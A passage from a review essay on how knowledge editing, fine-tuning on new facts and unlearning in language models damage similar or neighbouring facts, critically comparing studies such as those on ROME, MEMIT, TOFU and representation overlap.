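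Qwen's accuracy was 100% with fewer than 50 neighbours, 25.7% with 50 to 200, 17.0% with 200 to 500 and 11.3% with more than 1,000. Ray Barman and colleagues interpret this decline as interference in the model's weights.

The analysis does not report how many questions each group contained. The first group's score was perfect and the next group's was 25.7%, which suggests that the first group was very small. Without it, the score falls only from 25.7% to 11.3%. Popularity could explain some or all of that decline if the questions with many neighbours tended to be about obscure subjects. PopQA includes page views for its subjects, but the analysis does not control for them or for the relation each question asks about. A question about someone's occupation may resemble thousands of biographical sentences, and may also be harder than a question about a country's capital.

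The definition of a neighbour is also loose. A sentence counted if its cosine similarity to the question was above 0.4, but in a separate false-memory test, the same vector model needed a threshold of 0.864 to reject unrelated words. The paper describes the neighbours as facts in the training corpus, although the sample was not Qwen's training data. Its authors work for Sentra, which builds memory software, and declare financial interests in another company, Dynamis Labs. The paper's argument that larger models will not remove interference, and that memory needs new designs, suits Sentra's business. The result may still be right, but the paper is weak evidence that similar facts interfere.

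For edits, similar subjects should matter much less than other edits to the same subject. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) found that keys for the same subject in Qwen2.5-7B had an average cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.92 when a statement was reworded as a question or an instruction, while keys for different subjects averaged 0.04. A few pairs of different subjects can still have similar keys despite the low average.

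### Cue overload or a flaw in the keys?

A question about where the Space Needle is specifies the relation as well as the subject, so the building's opening year should not interfere with the answer. An unedited model can answer questions about both facts even though they share a key. The conflict arises because ROME and MEMIT compute a separate value for each edit.

Dong and colleagues showed how much the key matters by changing the word order. In "The name of the father of John Smith is", the relation comes before the subject and can affect the key. Putting the relation first raised the average distance between the keys for John Smith's facts from 0 to 10.5 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with about 26 between keys for different people. Edits succeeded more often when the keys were further apart. The number of facts about John Smith stayed the same, so it cannot explain the failures alone.

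Changing MEMIT to search for a single value that would produce all the new answers for a subject removed the conflict between values, but some of the difficulty remained. Success on John Smith's 100 facts rose to between 51% and 71%, still well below the 99% or 100% that MEMIT achieved with 100 different people. It is apparently hard to store that many new facts in a single vector.

Combined edits of this kind are also fragile. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the edited value and measured how much it could tolerate before accuracy on the original wording fell below 90%. The average limit was 92.9 for a single edit but 23.3 for several edits combined in one value. Rewording the prompt shifted the output by 26.1 on average, slightly more than the combined edits could tolerate. They conclude that this is why such edits fail when a user asks a question or gives an instruction. These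 averages don't show which individual edits will fail, but they suggest that combined edits have little margin.

The margin shrinks because each additional fact puts another requirement on the same vector, leaving fewer values that satisfy them all. The new facts did not directly oppose one another, since the gradients for different relations were nearly orthogonal during the search for the shared value.

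Most of the failures with several edits per subject therefore come from the way ROME, MEMIT and PMET compute keys and values. The failures that remain after merging the values resemble cue overload, because they come from attaching many answers to one subject. Geometry also explains them, since the answers have to share one vector. Both kinds of failure depend on how many facts the engineer changes, whereas ACT-R's fan includes all the facts attached to the subject.

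To test the fan rule directly, researchers could train a model on invented people with one, two, four or eight facts each. The model would need to see each fact equally often and know it equally well before they edited one fact per person. If edits became steadily less successful with each doubling of the number of facts, that would favour ACT-R's rule over the simple geometry of ROME. *The Curse of Popularity* (2024) used invented knowledge graphs to control how many links each subject had, but it studied deletion instead of edits.

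## Do edits and new facts damage similar facts most?

When a model learns new facts or receives a single edit, the facts most similar to the new ones usually change most. Facts are similar in this sense when they produce similar internal activity in the model, which a person comparing their meanings can easily miss. Hundreds of edits with a destructive method can damage dissimilar facts as much as similar ones.

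The psychological and geometric accounts both predict that edits and new facts damage similar facts most, so this finding does not favour either account. The experiments do help rule out other causes of the damage and show which kinds of similarity matter.

### Learning unknown facts

Kaplan and colleagues measured the damage that ordinary fine-tuning does. They first asked Qwen2.5-1.5B each factual question 20 times, with different worked examples in the prompt. They counted a fact as known if the model answered correctly every time, and as unknown if it never did. They then trained the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tested it on other known facts with the same four relations, such as the country a place is in.

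During the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the question format and answered up to 93% of the test questions correctly. As it then learned the unknown facts, its accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points. The decline ended once the model had learned them, and a control run without unknown facts showed no such loss. Two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, lost 11 to 12 points.

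The two larger models lost more, 18 to 19 points, on facts they had known less reliably before training. This fits the overlap formula, in which facts with small leads flip most easily.

The drop in accuracy also depended on how many new facts the model learned. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention weights, the model learned 1% of the unknown facts and kept 93% accuracy on the test questions. When they trained only the feed-forward blocks, it learned 94% of the unknown facts and accuracy fell to 78%, the same as with full training. Training only part of each feed-forward block gave results in between.

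The effect is smaller in more typical training. Kaplan and colleagues also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses in which facts come up only in passing. Accuracy on known facts rose from 82% to 87% and then fell to about 80%. It ended 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 points, or about six of the 229 test questions, below where it started.

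### Invented cities and random identifiers

Interference between similar facts is only one possible cause of this damage. Another is limited capacity, since storing new facts in a nearly full model may overwrite old ones. The model may also have learned to guess, because training rewards it for answering every question, including those it has no basis for answering.

To separate these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues taught the same model made-up facts about which country a place is in. Some places had invented names that recombined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. The others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The countries were real, and the questions and training procedure were the same for both kinds of name. They taught the model between a thousand and a million new facts.

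The model learned all the new facts in every case. With a million invented names, its accuracy on known places fell by 39 points. With random identifiers, the loss was at most 4 points, even with a million facts. If a general tendency to guess had caused the loss, it should have been similar in both cases, because the model had to answer the same number of questions about places it did not know.

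Limited capacity does not explain the difference either, since both sets contained the same number of facts. The model was probably also far from full. Specifying one of about 200 countries takes fewer than 8 bits, and a random eight-character identifier takes 32, so storing a million of these facts should take at most about 40 million bits, and the model has 1.5 billion weights. Severe damage can therefore occur before a model is full, though capacity might still matter in one close to its limit.

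The researchers then replaced one or two pieces of each invented name with pieces of random identifiers, to create intermediate levels of similarity. They measured similarity as the average cosine between the vectors for the new names and those for real cities, in the last layer of the model before training. These are the results for 10,000 new facts:

| Names in the new facts | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on known places |
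|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Invented names, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Invented names, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Invented names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The loss rose with similarity at every step, as the interference account predicts. But the overlap formula predicts the wrong result if we insert the measured similarities directly. The number of new facts times their mean squared overlap is about 200,000 for a million identifiers and about 5,000 for 10,000 invented names. The identifiers should therefore have done far more damage than the names, but they did less than half as much.

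A likely reason is that much of the 0.45 comes from something all the names have in common. Training would correct most changes in a shared direction, because they would also make other new facts wrong. The formula does at least predict the order in the table.

The identifiers also all begin with "Loc_", which makes it easy for the model to distinguish them from real places. This resembles the finding that people remember a first list better if they learn the second in a different room, since the room is also a distinctive cue that separates the new material from the old.

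It is less clear whether each new fact mainly damages the known facts closest to it. The experiment averaged accuracy over all the known places, so it did not test whether "Bergadena" harms Bergamo more than Tokyo. Much of the same pattern could appear if the model had learned to guess only for names that look like places. The model's vectors for known places did move about twice as far when it learned invented names as when it learned identifiers, so the training changed how it represents those places. But that change could have affected place names in general.

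### Does the new answer matter?

Kaplan and colleagues also varied the answers with a million facts, using real countries, invented country names or random labels, but this made almost no difference to the loss. It was 38 to 41 points whenever the places had invented names and about 4 points whenever they had identifiers.

This does not contradict Osgood's surface, on which the similarity of the responses decides whether new learning helps or harms, because nearly all the new answers in this experiment would have been wrong for any given known place. For Milan, "Greece" is as wrong as a random label. To test Osgood's prediction, the researchers would have had to teach the model that a set of invented Italian-sounding cities are all in Italy, then check whether it became better at locating Milan.

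*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) gives some support to the idea that the answers matter. It measured how close the key of an edited fact was to the keys of related facts. Edits did not carry over steadily better to related facts as the keys became closer. Closeness can help when the two facts need compatible changes, but it creates a conflict when they need different ones, a pattern Osgood also described in people.

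### Predicting which facts an edit will change

If similarity causes side effects, researchers should be able to predict them before making an edit. An early attempt, by Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, compared gradients. For each fact, they computed how the probability of its answer would change with each weight in the model. They then measured the similarity of two facts x and y as the cosine between these gradients:

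similarity(x, y) = cos(∇P(answer to x), ∇P(answer to y))

Qin and colleagues tested this measure, called GradSim, on GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B with edits from RippleEdits. Most of the tests covered facts that should change as a result of an edit. For example, if an edit makes the actor Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the model should infer that he speaks Arabic. The model did better on these facts when their gradients were more similar to those of the edited fact, with correlations of up to 0.85. The results fell into two clusters, which the researchers attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits, so some of the correlation may reflect the gap between the clusters.

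For facts that should have stayed the same, the paper found no significant correlation between similarity and change in probability. This doesn't rule out greater damage to similar facts, because increases in probability were counted as positive and decreases as negative. If some similar facts become much more probable and others much less, the correlation can be close to zero even though similarity predicts the size of the change.

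Baser and colleagues instead measured the size of the change and ignored its direction. They also used a simpler measure of similarity, CLARE, which runs both prompts through the unedited model, takes the vector at the last token of each subject in one middle layer, and computes the cosine between the two vectors. Each vector contains everything that attention and the feed-forward blocks have added by that layer, so it differs from the key that ROME uses.

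They collected 11,427 facts about 6,140 subjects from three existing datasets. For each of three models, they selected 1,000 pairs, each with one fact to edit and another that should stay the same. They made the edits with ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit and two methods that limit the weight change, PRUNE and RECT. Then they measured how much the log-probability of the other fact's original answer changed, and how much the model's scores for all possible next tokens changed overall. The table gives the range of rank correlations across the five methods. A correlation of 1 means that ranking the pairs by similarity gives the same order as ranking them by the size of the change.

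| Model | CLARE, original answer | CLARE, all token scores | GradSim, original answer | GradSim, all token scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.75–0.82 | 0.85–0.92 | 0.53–0.56 | 0.54–0.56 |
| GPT-J | 0.80–0.85 | 0.86–0.92 | 0.51–0.60 | 0.63–0.69 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.70–0.80 | 0.80–0.88 | 0.31–0.47 | 0.39–0.47 |

The similarity of internal activity before an edit is clearly related to what changes afterwards, but the relationship would probably look weaker in a random sample. Baser and colleagues chose pairs to cover a wide range of effects, measured by how much the token scores moved in a trial with AlphaEdit, and choosing cases by their outcome in this way usually raises a correlation.

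Suppose the correlation in a random sample were 0.5, and the selection made the spread of effects three times as wide. If the relationship follows a straight line, the correlation among the selected pairs would be

(0.5 × 3) / √(1 − 0.5² + 0.5² × 3²) = 0.87

These numbers are only an illustration, because the actual increase in spread is unknown. But most pairs in the corpus have a similarity between 0.2 and 0.6, and Baser and colleagues found that effects were small below about 0.7. Most pairs in a random sample would therefore hardly change, leaving much less variation for similarity to predict.

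A second analysis makes the exact values for Llama 3 less certain. It used the same methods, pairs and layer, but its correlations with the change in token scores were 0.62 to 0.71, compared with 0.80 to 0.88 in the main results. The corpus averages nearly two facts per subject, so pairs about the same subject may account for some of the highest similarities. The conflict between edits to one subject has already shown that such facts are especially vulnerable to damage.

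The comparison between CLARE and GradSim is more reliable, because both used the same pairs. Its result does not count against the geometric account, even though that account uses gradients to predict the effect of training. GradSim compares the gradients of the original answers across the whole model, while an edit installs a different answer and changes only a few layers. GradSim also uses the cosine, which ignores the size of the gradients, and that size affects how far a fact moves.

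### High similarity without much change

CLARE is better at identifying which facts are at risk than at predicting what will happen to each one. Baser and colleagues found that the effects of edits on other facts became larger and more variable as similarity rose. When they edited GPT-2 XL to give London as the capital of Denmark, the probability of "Stockholm" as the capital of Sweden changed by only about 7%, although the two facts had a similarity of 0.88.

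Some of their other examples of minimal effects are less convincing. After an edit that made English the official language of Germany, the log-probability of "Polish" as the official language of Poland changed by 1.43 in Llama 3, which is roughly a fourfold change in probability.

The measure based on all token scores has the opposite problem, because it can register a change that doesn't affect the model's behaviour. For example, an edit that raises every token's score by the same amount leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The correlations with the original answer are therefore better evidence about damage, though they also count cases where a correct answer becomes more probable.

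Baser and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. Kaplan and colleagues varied how similar the names were and kept the rest of the task constant, so their experiment is stronger evidence that similarity causes the damage. But they used fine-tuning and tested only one relation. The two studies support each other because each covers a case the other leaves out.

### Surprising words spread further

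The amount of damage depends on more than similarity, since a new fact also spreads further when the model assigns it a low probability. To study this, Sun and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro write their 1,320 texts around 12 keywords, three for each of four themes (colours, places, jobs and foods). The text about joy and vermilion belonged to the colour theme.

They inserted each text separately into 20 to 40 consecutive training steps while the model was learning other material. Before and after, they gave the model otherwise unrelated prompts on the same theme, such as "The color of sand typically is". They measured a keyword's spread as its probability after training divided by its probability before, averaged over these prompts.

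The researchers compared eight measurements taken before training, including the text's length, its readability and the model's overall prediction error on it. The best predictor of whether a keyword would spread into the other prompts was the probability the model gave it at its place in the text. Keywords with a probability below about one in a thousand spread, while more probable keywords hardly did. The pattern appeared in PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama models.

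Sun and colleagues found the relationship separately for each keyword, across 110 texts that they tested with the same prompts. Each keyword's starting probability on those prompts was therefore the same for every text, and only its probability within the text differed. So although a ratio can mislead because a word with a low starting probability has more room to rise, that does not explain this result.

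They also tested whether the surprise causes the spread. They rewrote the 48 texts whose keywords had spread most so that each text led up to its keyword more gradually, which made the keyword more probable. The median spread fell by 75% in PaLM-2 and by 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original texts. Rewriting also changes other words, so the test does not completely isolate the effect of probability. But simpler rewrites reduced the spread less, as did adding statements of what the text implied.

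Geometry explains part of this. Each training step pushes the model only slightly toward a new answer if the model already gives that answer a high probability. A surprising fact also needs a larger total push. To raise a keyword's probability to 90%, training must increase its log-odds by about 4.4 from a starting probability of one in ten, 9.1 from one in a thousand, and 13.7 from one in a hundred thousand.

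These amounts increase steadily, however, which gives no reason to expect a threshold at one in a thousand. If the size of the push fully explained the spread, a keyword should also spread further whenever the model learns its text more thoroughly. Sun and colleagues saw this link in PaLM-2 during the first five training steps, but not in Llama or Gemma. They say they do not know the mechanism.

The spread also depended on similarity. A colour word spread much more into other prompts about colours than into prompts about countries or jobs. When the researchers trained a model on two texts with different themes at once, neither text changed how far the other's keyword spread. They tested only pairs, so larger numbers of texts might still interact.

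These results may also apply to tests of knowledge edits. CounterFact consists of false facts to which the model assigns low probability before the edit. If edits behave like fine-tuning in this respect, CounterFact edits will tend to spread more than corrections that already have a moderate probability.

### Prompts that mention the edited subject

An edit can also change an answer about a dissimilar subject if the prompt mentions the edited one. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) showed this with a small change to CounterFact. In CounterFact's usual neighbourhood test, researchers might edit the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English, then ask the model for the native language of Montesquieu. The paper's version, CounterFact+, puts the edited statement first: "The mother tongue of Danielle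 Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is".

The table shows the percentage of neighbourhood prompts on which the model still assigned a higher probability to the correct answer than to the one from the edit. Each edit was made alone. "Fine-tuning" means fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes.

| Model and method | Usual prompt | Prompt that states the edit first | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
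| GPT-2 XL, no edit | 78 | 52 | 26 |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning | 71 | 38 | 33 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77 | 32 | 45 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 76 | 14 | 62 |
| GPT-J, no edit | 83 | 63 | 20 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning | 79 | 54 | 25 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 82 | 40 | 42 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 79 | 33 | 46 |

On the usual prompts, all three methods seem nearly harmless in GPT-J. Stating the edit at the start of the prompt lowers their scores sharply, but it also lowers the unedited model's score by 20 points. This 20-point drop comes from interference in the prompt, since the model has just read "English" in a similar sentence and tends to repeat it. The model edited with ROME loses 46 points, and the additional 26 are a better estimate of the hidden side effect.

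The side effect extends beyond closely related questions. After an edit with ROME changed the Louvre's location to Rome, GPT-2 Medium completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome" if the prompt had mentioned the Louvre. The edit also made related words such as "Vatican" more likely. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues call such edits "loud facts". The usual test misses the effect on "Vatican" because it compares only the probabilities of the old and new answers.

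A simple explanation for the wrong answer is that the Louvre's own key appears in the longer prompt, so the edited layer returns the new value at that position. Later layers can then carry that value to the end of the prompt, where the model is completing a sentence about Obama. Overlap between the keys for Obama and the Louvre can't explain the wrong answer, since it would matter just as much in a prompt that did not mention the Louvre.

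Later work suggests that attention does this. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) cites research that links side effects to excessive attention in edited models, and concludes that ROME and MEMIT edits rely on this excess to work. If so, reducing it could also weaken the edit.

### Meaning, wording and internal activity

Whether two facts concern related things, which is how people usually judge their similarity, is a poor guide to the side effects of an edit. In *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024) compared this kind of similarity with similarity between the facts' vectors. They used about 30,000 facts from a knowledge graph, in which a link between two entities represents a fact about them. They edited GPT-2 XL and measured the change in perplexity, which rises when a model gets worse at predicting text.

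Facts closer to the edit in the knowledge graph were not consistently damaged more. In one test with a single ROME edit, perplexity fell by 2.2 for facts directly linked to the edited one and rose by 4.7 for facts with no connection to it. When Wang and colleagues instead linked facts by the similarity of their vectors, perplexity rose by about 1 for the closest facts and fell by about 1 for the unconnected ones. These are small changes in one small model, but they suggest that similarity between vectors predicts damage better than links between the things the facts describe.

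They also concluded that a single edit substantially changes only a few facts. That conclusion depends on their definition, which counts a change as substantial if it is more than two standard deviations above the average. In the roughly bell-shaped distribution they observed, only about 2% of facts can pass this threshold, no matter how large the changes are.

Similar wording can create similar internal activity even when the meanings conflict. After the edit that made DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". Qin and colleagues found that the original and negated statements had very similar gradients. When asked which language DiCaprio speaks, the edited models often answered "Syria" instead of "Arabic". For that question, the gradient for "Syria" was closer to the edited fact's gradient than the gradient for "Arabic" was.

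Conversely, an edit may not carry over to a statement that has the same meaning but little internal similarity. When Qin and colleagues edited a fact in one language of a bilingual Chinese and English model, the model did poorly when asked about it in the other language. The gradients for the two versions had a similarity near zero.

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested the role of wording more directly in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*. After making edits with AlphaEdit, they asked about other subjects, either copying the edit's wording and changing only the subject or asking for the same information in different words. The model's top answer changed for 56.6% of the prompts with similar wording and 49.3% of those with different wording. Shared wording therefore added to the disturbance, but most of it occurred even when the wording differed.

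Shared prompt wording may also contribute to the high correlations that Baser and colleagues report. Their 11,427 facts use only 212 prompt formats, or about 54 facts per format. In a prompt such as "The place of burial of Audrey Hepburn is", the relation comes before the name, so the vector at the end of the name can reflect the format as well as the person. Two people with little in common could therefore have similar vectors because their prompts share a format.

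The experiment with invented cities does not separate wording from meaning either. Kaplan and colleagues describe the overlap between invented and real names as semantic, but they created it by recombining pieces of words. "Bergadena" has no history, location or other facts that could connect it to Milan. The model still tends to treat such names as places. A probe trained to recognise cities gave real cities an average probability of 91%, invented names 71% and random identifiers 29%. The spelling of a name apparently leads the model to assign it to a category, so the damage could come from the similar spelling or the shared category.

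Internal similarity often links facts that a person would not think to check. Baser and colleagues found that in GPT-J, the fact "Kate Winslet is a British citizen" had a similarity above 0.7 with 1,257 other facts, about 11% of their corpus. One cluster of closely connected facts contained 397 subjects, and 88% of its links joined facts about different subjects. The researchers did not edit each fact and count the damage, so these numbers describe only which facts were at risk. They still suggest that testing only the facts closest in meaning to an edit would miss many possible side effects.

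Similarity predicts which facts will be harmed less well once a long series of edits has severely damaged the whole model. Wang and colleagues found that 200 ROME edits to randomly chosen facts raised perplexity by about 360 for the facts most similar to the edited ones and by about 416 for facts with no similar edit. MEMIT did far less damage, and after 200 of its edits the most similar facts were still the worst affected, with perplexity rising by 1.5, compared with 0.9 for facts with no similar edit.

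## Why does unlearning damage neighbouring knowledge?

Like editing a model or teaching it new facts, unlearning does the most damage to the knowledge closest to its target. It is less clear what makes knowledge close, since studies point to a shared topic, similar internal activity or questions with the same wording. Unlearning does this damage even when no new answer replaces the old one, so retroactive interference explains it less well than it explains the side effects of edits.

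### Damage in order of closeness

Maini and colleagues saw this pattern in 2024 with TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors. They had Llama-2-7B unlearn 10 of them, using gradient ascent on the forget set and ordinary training on the retain set, then scored how closely the wording of its answers matched the correct ones. Scores fell sharply for both the forgotten authors and the remaining invented ones. They fell less for real authors and hardly changed for general facts about the world. Maini and colleagues took this as a sign that related knowledge is entangled, though they did not measure any overlap inside the model.

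Knowledge of the remaining invented authors declined most, even though the model was training on questions about them. But the method uses only one retained question for each forgotten one, so in five passes through 200 forgotten questions, the model trains on at most 1,000 of the 3,800 retained questions.

The three groups also differ in other ways. The model learned about the invented authors in a short fine-tuning run, but it knew the real authors and general facts from its original training. GPT-4 also wrote the questions about forgotten and retained authors from the same instructions, so the two sets are similar. Either difference could help produce the same order.

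In *What Should LLMs Forget*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) measured how close each retained example was to the forget set in the model's internal activity. They computed the distance from the example's vector to the forget set's average vector, giving less weight to directions in which the forgotten examples varied a lot. Retained examples nearest the forget set degraded most, measured by how far the model's answers moved from its original ones. This is a correlation, but the order of the distances hardly changed during training, so a developer could use them before unlearning to predict which examples would degrade most.

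General tests can miss damage to neighbouring knowledge. Xu and colleagues used NPO, the preference-style method of Zhang and colleagues, to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn facts about real people. The model's score fell from 76.9 to 31.5 on those facts and from 87.6 to 72.1 on neighbouring facts. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 63.3% to 62.8%.

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, worked out how closeness should affect the damage in linear regression. Gradient ascent on one forgotten point, x_f, moves the weights only along that point's vector. The prediction for a retained point, x_q, therefore shifts in proportion to the dot product of the two vectors. Compared with a model retrained without x_f, the expected extra squared error is approximately

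(x_q · x_f)² × c × σ²

Here σ² is the variance of the noise in the data, and c depends on the forgotten point and on the number and size of the steps, but not on the retained point. Doubling the overlap quadruples the damage. Similarly, after unlearning the handwritten digit 9, an image classifier lost more accuracy on digits whose internal vectors were closer to those for 9.

The comparison with a retrained model matters because some changes to neighbouring knowledge are not damage. For example, a model trained without any biology texts would probably also answer medical questions less accurately. The studies of language models discussed here compare the unlearned model with the original, so the side effects they report may include some of these changes.

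Dolgova and Stich also analysed a method that trains the model on random answers to the forgotten examples. In their linear setting, adding enough training on the retain set corrects the predictions for the retained examples, but predictions for new inputs that overlap with the forget set can still be wrong. A test that reuses the retained training questions can therefore miss damage to the model's answers on similar questions it was not trained on.

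### Forecasting the damage

In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured how damage spreads when the forget set consists of ordinary text. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics, using vectors from a small separate model, and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each topic. They unlearned each of the 100 sets separately in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL, which trains a model on an adjusted version of its own predictions.

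With gradient ascent on Llama, perplexity rose to 5.20 times its original value on the forget sets, 3.80 times on other passages about the same topic, and 2.42 times on passages about other topics. The order was the same for both models and all three methods, but NPO and UNDIAL had much smaller effects.

Perplexity is an exponential measure, so these ratios are easier to compare on a log scale. On that scale, the damage to passages about the same topic was about 81% as large as the damage to the forget sets, and the damage to passages about other topics was about 54% as large. Much of the damage from gradient ascent was therefore general rather than specific to the topic.

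A quiz based on the passages gave weaker evidence that closeness matters. After gradient ascent, Llama's accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on the forget sets, but the drops on the same topic (3.6 points) and on other topics (2.9 points) were almost the same.

Su and colleagues then tried to predict the damage without running the unlearning. They described each pairing of a forget set with a test set by 80 features of the texts, such as their length, vocabulary and the distance between their average vectors. They trained three statistical models to predict from these features how much the test set would be damaged relative to the forget set. They held out each of nine topics in turn for testing and reserved a tenth topic for a final test.

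The best statistical model in each case explained between 58% and 89% of the variation on the tenth topic, but a developer would not always know which model to choose. For gradient ascent on Qwen, the three models explained 75%, 50% and 26%, and the one that explained 75% had been the least accurate on the other nine topics.

The distance between the average vectors was the strongest single predictor, with less damage when the two sets were further apart. To see whether the other features added anything, the researchers compared predictions with the actual damage to Llama. The table shows the rank correlations:

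| Unlearning method | Average vectors only | All features |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| NPO | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| UNDIAL | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Elsewhere, the paper gives correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL with all features, so the size of these values is uncertain. The comparison still suggests that closeness of topic accounts for much, but not always all, of what can be predicted.

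### Separating biology from other knowledge

These measurements cannot show that overlap inside the model causes the damage, because passages close to the forget set may also differ from others in difficulty or familiarity. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested whether overlap is the cause in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* by changing the model while keeping the data and unlearning methods the same.

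In one study, researchers trained six models of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. The forget set was the articles on biology, which made up about 3.7% of the text. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment formed an adjacent set, and all other articles formed the retain set.

To separate biology from the rest, they used selective gradient masking. This training method reserves a small part of each layer for one subject, in this case one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons. It handles the articles in three ways:

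- Biology articles change only the weights in the reserved part.
- For a random tenth of the other articles, the method switches the reserved part off, so the rest of the model learns to work without it.
- The remaining articles train the whole model as usual.

The first model had only ordinary training. The others used masking for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training steps. With masking, developers can remove a subject by deleting the reserved part, but Wybitul and colleagues left it in place. They also applied the unlearning methods without using any information about how they had trained the models.

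They next checked whether masking had separated the subjects. They averaged the model's final-layer vectors over each article excerpt, which gave one point per excerpt, and used three measures to compare the points for different sets. One measure compares the spread within each set with the distance between the sets. Biology moved away from the retain set on all three measures as masking increased, with the largest change between 40% and 60%. The retain and adjacent sets served as a control, because masking treated them alike. They also moved apart, but only a third to a quarter as much.

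The researchers applied three unlearning methods to every model. The first combined weighted gradient ascent with training on the retain set, and the second was RMU. The third, weight divergence regularisation, trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their original values.

A model that forgets less will usually lose less of everything else, so a fair comparison needs equal forgetting. The researchers ran each method with several settings and five random seeds, then compared the models at the point where the prediction error on biology had risen by 0.4. This corresponds to a 49% rise in perplexity. The table shows how much more the model without masking lost than the most separated models:

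| Unlearning method | Loss on the retain set | Loss on the adjacent set |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times as much | About 4 times as much |
| RMU | About 4 times as much | No clear difference |
| Weight divergence regularisation | About 1.3 times as much | Somewhat more |

The evidence is clearest for weighted gradient ascent, where the models with at least 60% masking lost much less than the others. This matches the jump in separation between 40% and 60%. RMU did very little damage to the retain set in any model, so its factor-of-four difference is between two small losses. The model with 20% masking also did about as well under RMU as the most separated models. For weight divergence regularisation, the differences were within the margin of error.

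That third method never trains on the forget set, which may explain its weaker result. It has no step that pushes directly against biology, so the overlap between biology and other subjects does less damage to them.

All six models used the same articles and unlearning methods, so neither can explain the differences between models. Earlier studies of overlap had varied one or the other. The researchers also measured each model's losses relative to its own performance before unlearning, because the models did not start out equally good.

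The main remaining alternative explanation is that concentrated knowledge might be easier to remove, regardless of overlap. Masking directs biology knowledge into a small part of the network, so it changes where the knowledge is as well as how much it overlaps with other knowledge. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training could have changed properties other than overlap. They also trained only one model at each level of masking, so the odd result at 20% could be due to chance.

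The experiment is the strongest evidence here that overlap makes unlearning more damaging, though the models are very small and the test covers only one subject. It is the unlearning counterpart to the fine-tuning experiment with invented city names.

### Questions with the same wording

Chang and Lee (2025) found that unlearning facts about a person did more damage to answers to questions with the same wording than to facts about related people or people in the same profession. Researchers have often assumed that the damage falls mainly on facts about these two groups.

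In one experiment, researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn ten prominent people and compared three kinds of neighbour. For J.K. Rowling, a neighbour by profession would be another author, such as Ian McEwan, and a neighbour by association would be Daniel Radcliffe, who starred in the Harry Potter films. The third kind was a question with the same form as a forgotten one, such as "When was X born?", but about someone or something outside the other two groups.

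To compare the wording, Chang and Lee masked the names and dates and counted the character changes needed to turn one question into the other. On a scale from 0 to 1, questions in the same-wording group had a similarity of at least 0.75 to the forgotten ones, and those in the other groups had at most 0.4.

When four unlearning methods were adjusted to produce similar amounts of forgetting, the same-wording questions consistently lost the most of the three groups, and the other two lost about equally. Questions that shared both wording and topic with the forget set lost even more. The same-wording questions also lost more than questions about other authors when Llama-2-7B unlearned two authors from TOFU.

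Among the same-wording questions, unlearning usually did more damage to those about companies, products and creative works than to those about people. All the forgotten entities were people, so if similarity between subjects were the main cause, the damage should have been greatest for questions about people.

However, the experiment counted two people as neighbours only if their Wikipedia pages linked to each other. Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta (2026), in *Standard vs. Modular Sampling*, object that this rule misses obvious connections. The page on the Italian historian Benedetto Varchi links to Florence, where he was born, but the page on Florence does not link back. Unlearning Varchi's birthplace could still damage what a model knows about Florence. Chang and Lee's result therefore shows that wording matters more than links between people, but not that it matters more than every connection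 in meaning.

### Do the results conflict?

The studies use "neighbour" for different things:

| Study | What counts as a neighbour |
|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues | Other invented authors, then real authors |
| Xu and colleagues | Retained examples with nearby vectors in the same model |
| Dolgova and Stich | Examples whose vectors overlap with the forgotten ones |
| Su and colleagues | Passages on the same topic, according to a separate model |
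| Wybitul and colleagues | Subjects close to biology, such as medicine |
| Chang and Lee | People in the same profession, associated people, or questions with the same wording |

Most of the results are compatible, because a question's internal vector can reflect both its subject and its wording, and the retained examples nearest the forget set may be close for either reason. The forget set in the experiments with Wikipedia text contained no questions, so repeated question forms cannot explain the damage there. Shared topic is the most likely cause.

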